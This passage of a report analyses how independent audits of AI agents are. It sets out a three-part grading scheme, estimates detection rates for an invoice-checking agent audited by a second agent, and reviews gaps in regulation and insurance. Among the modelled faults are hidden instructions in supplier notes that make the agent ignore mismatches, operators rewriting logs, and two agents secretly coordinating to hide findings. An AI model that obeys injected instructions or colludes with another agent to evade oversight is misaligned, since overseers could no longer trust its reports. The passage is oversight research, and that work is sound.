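METR is a separate organisation, and most rules would call it independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander, whose common-cause model appeared earlier, propose grading independence on three scales. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone seeking an undeserved approval needs to exploit only one weakness.

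| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and audited system share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Same model version, tools and safeguards | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some tools, safeguards or hosting in common | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates records from the start |
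| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, with enforceable access | No AI component or data connection | Someone who breaks into the secure hardware |

If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the audit can score at most 1 for shared components. A named person must sign the opinion, even if AI systems gathered all the evidence.

On these scales, Anthropic's 26 percent estimate would get 0 or 1 for shared components, since Claude models rated Claude's work. METR's assessment would probably get 2 for control, and would get no higher than 1 for evidence unless Anthropic's records were protected against later changes. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its internal risk teams. This would let them see more, but the control grade would stay at 2 as long as Anthropic chose the evaluators.

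Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an AI agent that handles a company's purchases. It compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, and reports anything that doesn't match. The company's internal audit team uses a second agent to repeat the comparison. This agent has the same model and data connections, and relies on ordinary logs that the provider keeps.

The audit gets 1 for control, because another team in the company runs it. It gets 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0, the same grade the purchasing agent would get for certifying itself.

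### Where the 5.9 percent comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how many of the purchasing agent's missed faults this audit would find. They consider four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that makes the agent ignore a mismatch, a duplicate invoice from a supplier with a different payee, an operator rewriting the log afterwards, and the two agents secretly coordinating to hide a finding. In the model, an auditor can't detect log-rewriting or coordination from ordinary logs, so the internal audit finds none of those faults.

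For hidden instructions and duplicate invoices, the calculation has two steps. Suppose the purchasing agent misses 100 faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 of these misses have a cause that also affects the auditing agent, which therefore misses them too. It catches nearly all of the other 10, or about 9.9 on average. They also assume that the internal team reports only 60 percent of what the agent catches:

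share brought to light = 0.099 × 0.6 = 0.059, or 5.9 percent

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the 90 and 60 percent figures, and a 10 percent miss rate for each agent, rather than measuring them. If the share of misses with a common cause varies from 80 to 95 percent and the reporting rate from 40 to 80 percent, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. They warn against treating any of these figures as expected detection rates for a real system.

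The human auditors in this calculation only pass on the second agent's findings. A real audit team that also checked a sample of invoices itself would find more. The 5.9 percent therefore estimates what one extra AI agent contributes, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's description of it as "a conventional internal audit" is too broad. The model also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would appear perfect.

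### An independent firm that runs the same model

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the same method to compare other arrangements. They assume that an outside firm reports 90 percent of what it catches and that an auditor appointed by a regulator reports everything.

| Audit | Grades (control, components, evidence) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
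| Internal team, same model, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, protected records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models and fixed rules, protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different models and fixed rules, protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different models and fixed rules, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

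An outside firm that runs the audited company's own model finds 8.9 percent of the hidden instructions, while an internal team with different models finds 51.6 percent. A company could therefore pay for a respected outside auditor and get a weaker check than its own staff could provide.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption about common causes. If 90 percent of the auditor's misses have a cause in common with the purchasing agent's, the correlation between their errors is 0.89. The measured correlations given earlier were 0.36 to 0.53 within a family, 0.26 to 0.46 across families, and roughly 0.7 to 0.95 for one model's repeated votes. If both agents miss 10 percent of faults, the auditor catches this share of what the other missed:

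share caught = 0.9 × (1 − error correlation)

The next table applies these measured correlations and keeps the assumed reporting rates.

| Auditor's model | Caught | Reported by an internal team | Reported by an outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 5–27% | 3–16% | 4–24% |
| Different model, same family | 42–58% | 25–35% | 38–52% |
| Different family | 49–67% | 29–40% | 44–60% |

If the outside firm uses the same model as the company it audits, the internal team with a different family's model still does better. But if the firm uses a different model from the same family, it does about as well as that internal team or better, because it reports more of what it finds. The correlations come mostly from tests with multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, and nobody has measured them for such audits. Still, they suggest that a second copy of the same model is the worst choice, and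 that switching from a related model to another family's helps less than the three-part grading implies.

A developer's name is also an imperfect guide to a model's lineage, because one company may have trained its model on another's output. An auditor can ask which model a firm uses, but the firm may not know what that model was trained on.

Fixed rules are a more dependable part of the remedy. An ordinary program can find a duplicate invoice by comparing invoice numbers, amounts and payees, whichever model missed it. But it can't catch a hidden instruction that it has no rule for. When Ghanem and Al-Bander credited fixed rules in their best technical set-up only where those rules apply, the internal team's result for hidden instructions fell from 51.6 to 30.6 percent.

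The overall grade also doesn't always rank audits correctly. An internal team with the best components and evidence gets only 1, yet in the main version of the model it exposes at least 51.6 percent of every kind of fault. An audit with 2 on all three scales exposes only 45.8 percent for three of the four kinds. The regulator's auditor in the last row also gets 1 and finds no rewritten logs. Taking the lowest grade is still much safer than taking the average. The average overstated how well an audit handled its worst kind of fault in 92 percent of the 64 possible combinations of grades, compared with 27 percent for the lowest grade. A buyer should ask for all three grades, since a low grade on each scale calls for a different repair.

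### What the rules ask

Under Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system shows that the system meets the Act's requirements either through internal controls or through a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the article doesn't address which technical components the assessor shares with the system, or whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but doesn't require protection against tampering.

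In June 2026, the EU adopted an amendment that postpones these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for the bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. It requires these bodies to be impartial, but Ghanem and Al-Bander find nothing in it about shared models or altered records. A certifier with no financial tie to a company could therefore still examine it using the company's own model.

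Other rules have the same gap. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditor's relationship with the company. Under British guidance from September 2026, public bodies should have AI systems tested by people outside the project team. A department could follow that advice, record a lower risk and never learn that the testers had used the same model as the system. In financial auditing, a review of Britain's six largest firms found that none formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality.

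None of these rules covers which model an auditor uses. Disclosure would take little effort, since an audit report could name the model and version in one line. Companies may object to disclosing their suppliers, but under Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme they could refuse and accept the lower grade. A regulator could also require the auditor to repeat the most important checks with a fixed program or by hand, which would help even where the models' lineage is unclear.

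### What liability and insurance could add

Disclosure does little if nobody acts on it. Catalini and colleagues propose liability and compulsory insurance, which could give firms a reason to act. But shared errors make such insurance harder to provide, because failures with a common cause tend to happen together.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year on average. If the losses are unrelated, the chance of ten or more in one year is less than one in a million, so a reserve of $10 million is ample. Now suppose every firm relies on the same checker, and losses happen only when one of the checker's blind spots affects all the firms at once. The insurer still pays $1 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other.

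An insurer that looked at each firm separately would see no difference between these cases. It would have to ask which models its clients use to do and check their work, and charge more when too many depend on the same one. Insurers therefore have a commercial reason to ask a question that the rules omit. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that their three grades could help buyers and insurers compare audits before the EU's postponed duties take effect.

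Insurers would also need trustworthy records. After a loss, the insurer has to find out whether the checker raised a warning and whether anyone ignored it. If the firm's operators, who have the most to lose, can rewrite the log, they control the evidence. Protected records would help settle the claim even if the checker and the agent used the same model, but if both missed the problem, there would be no warning to record.
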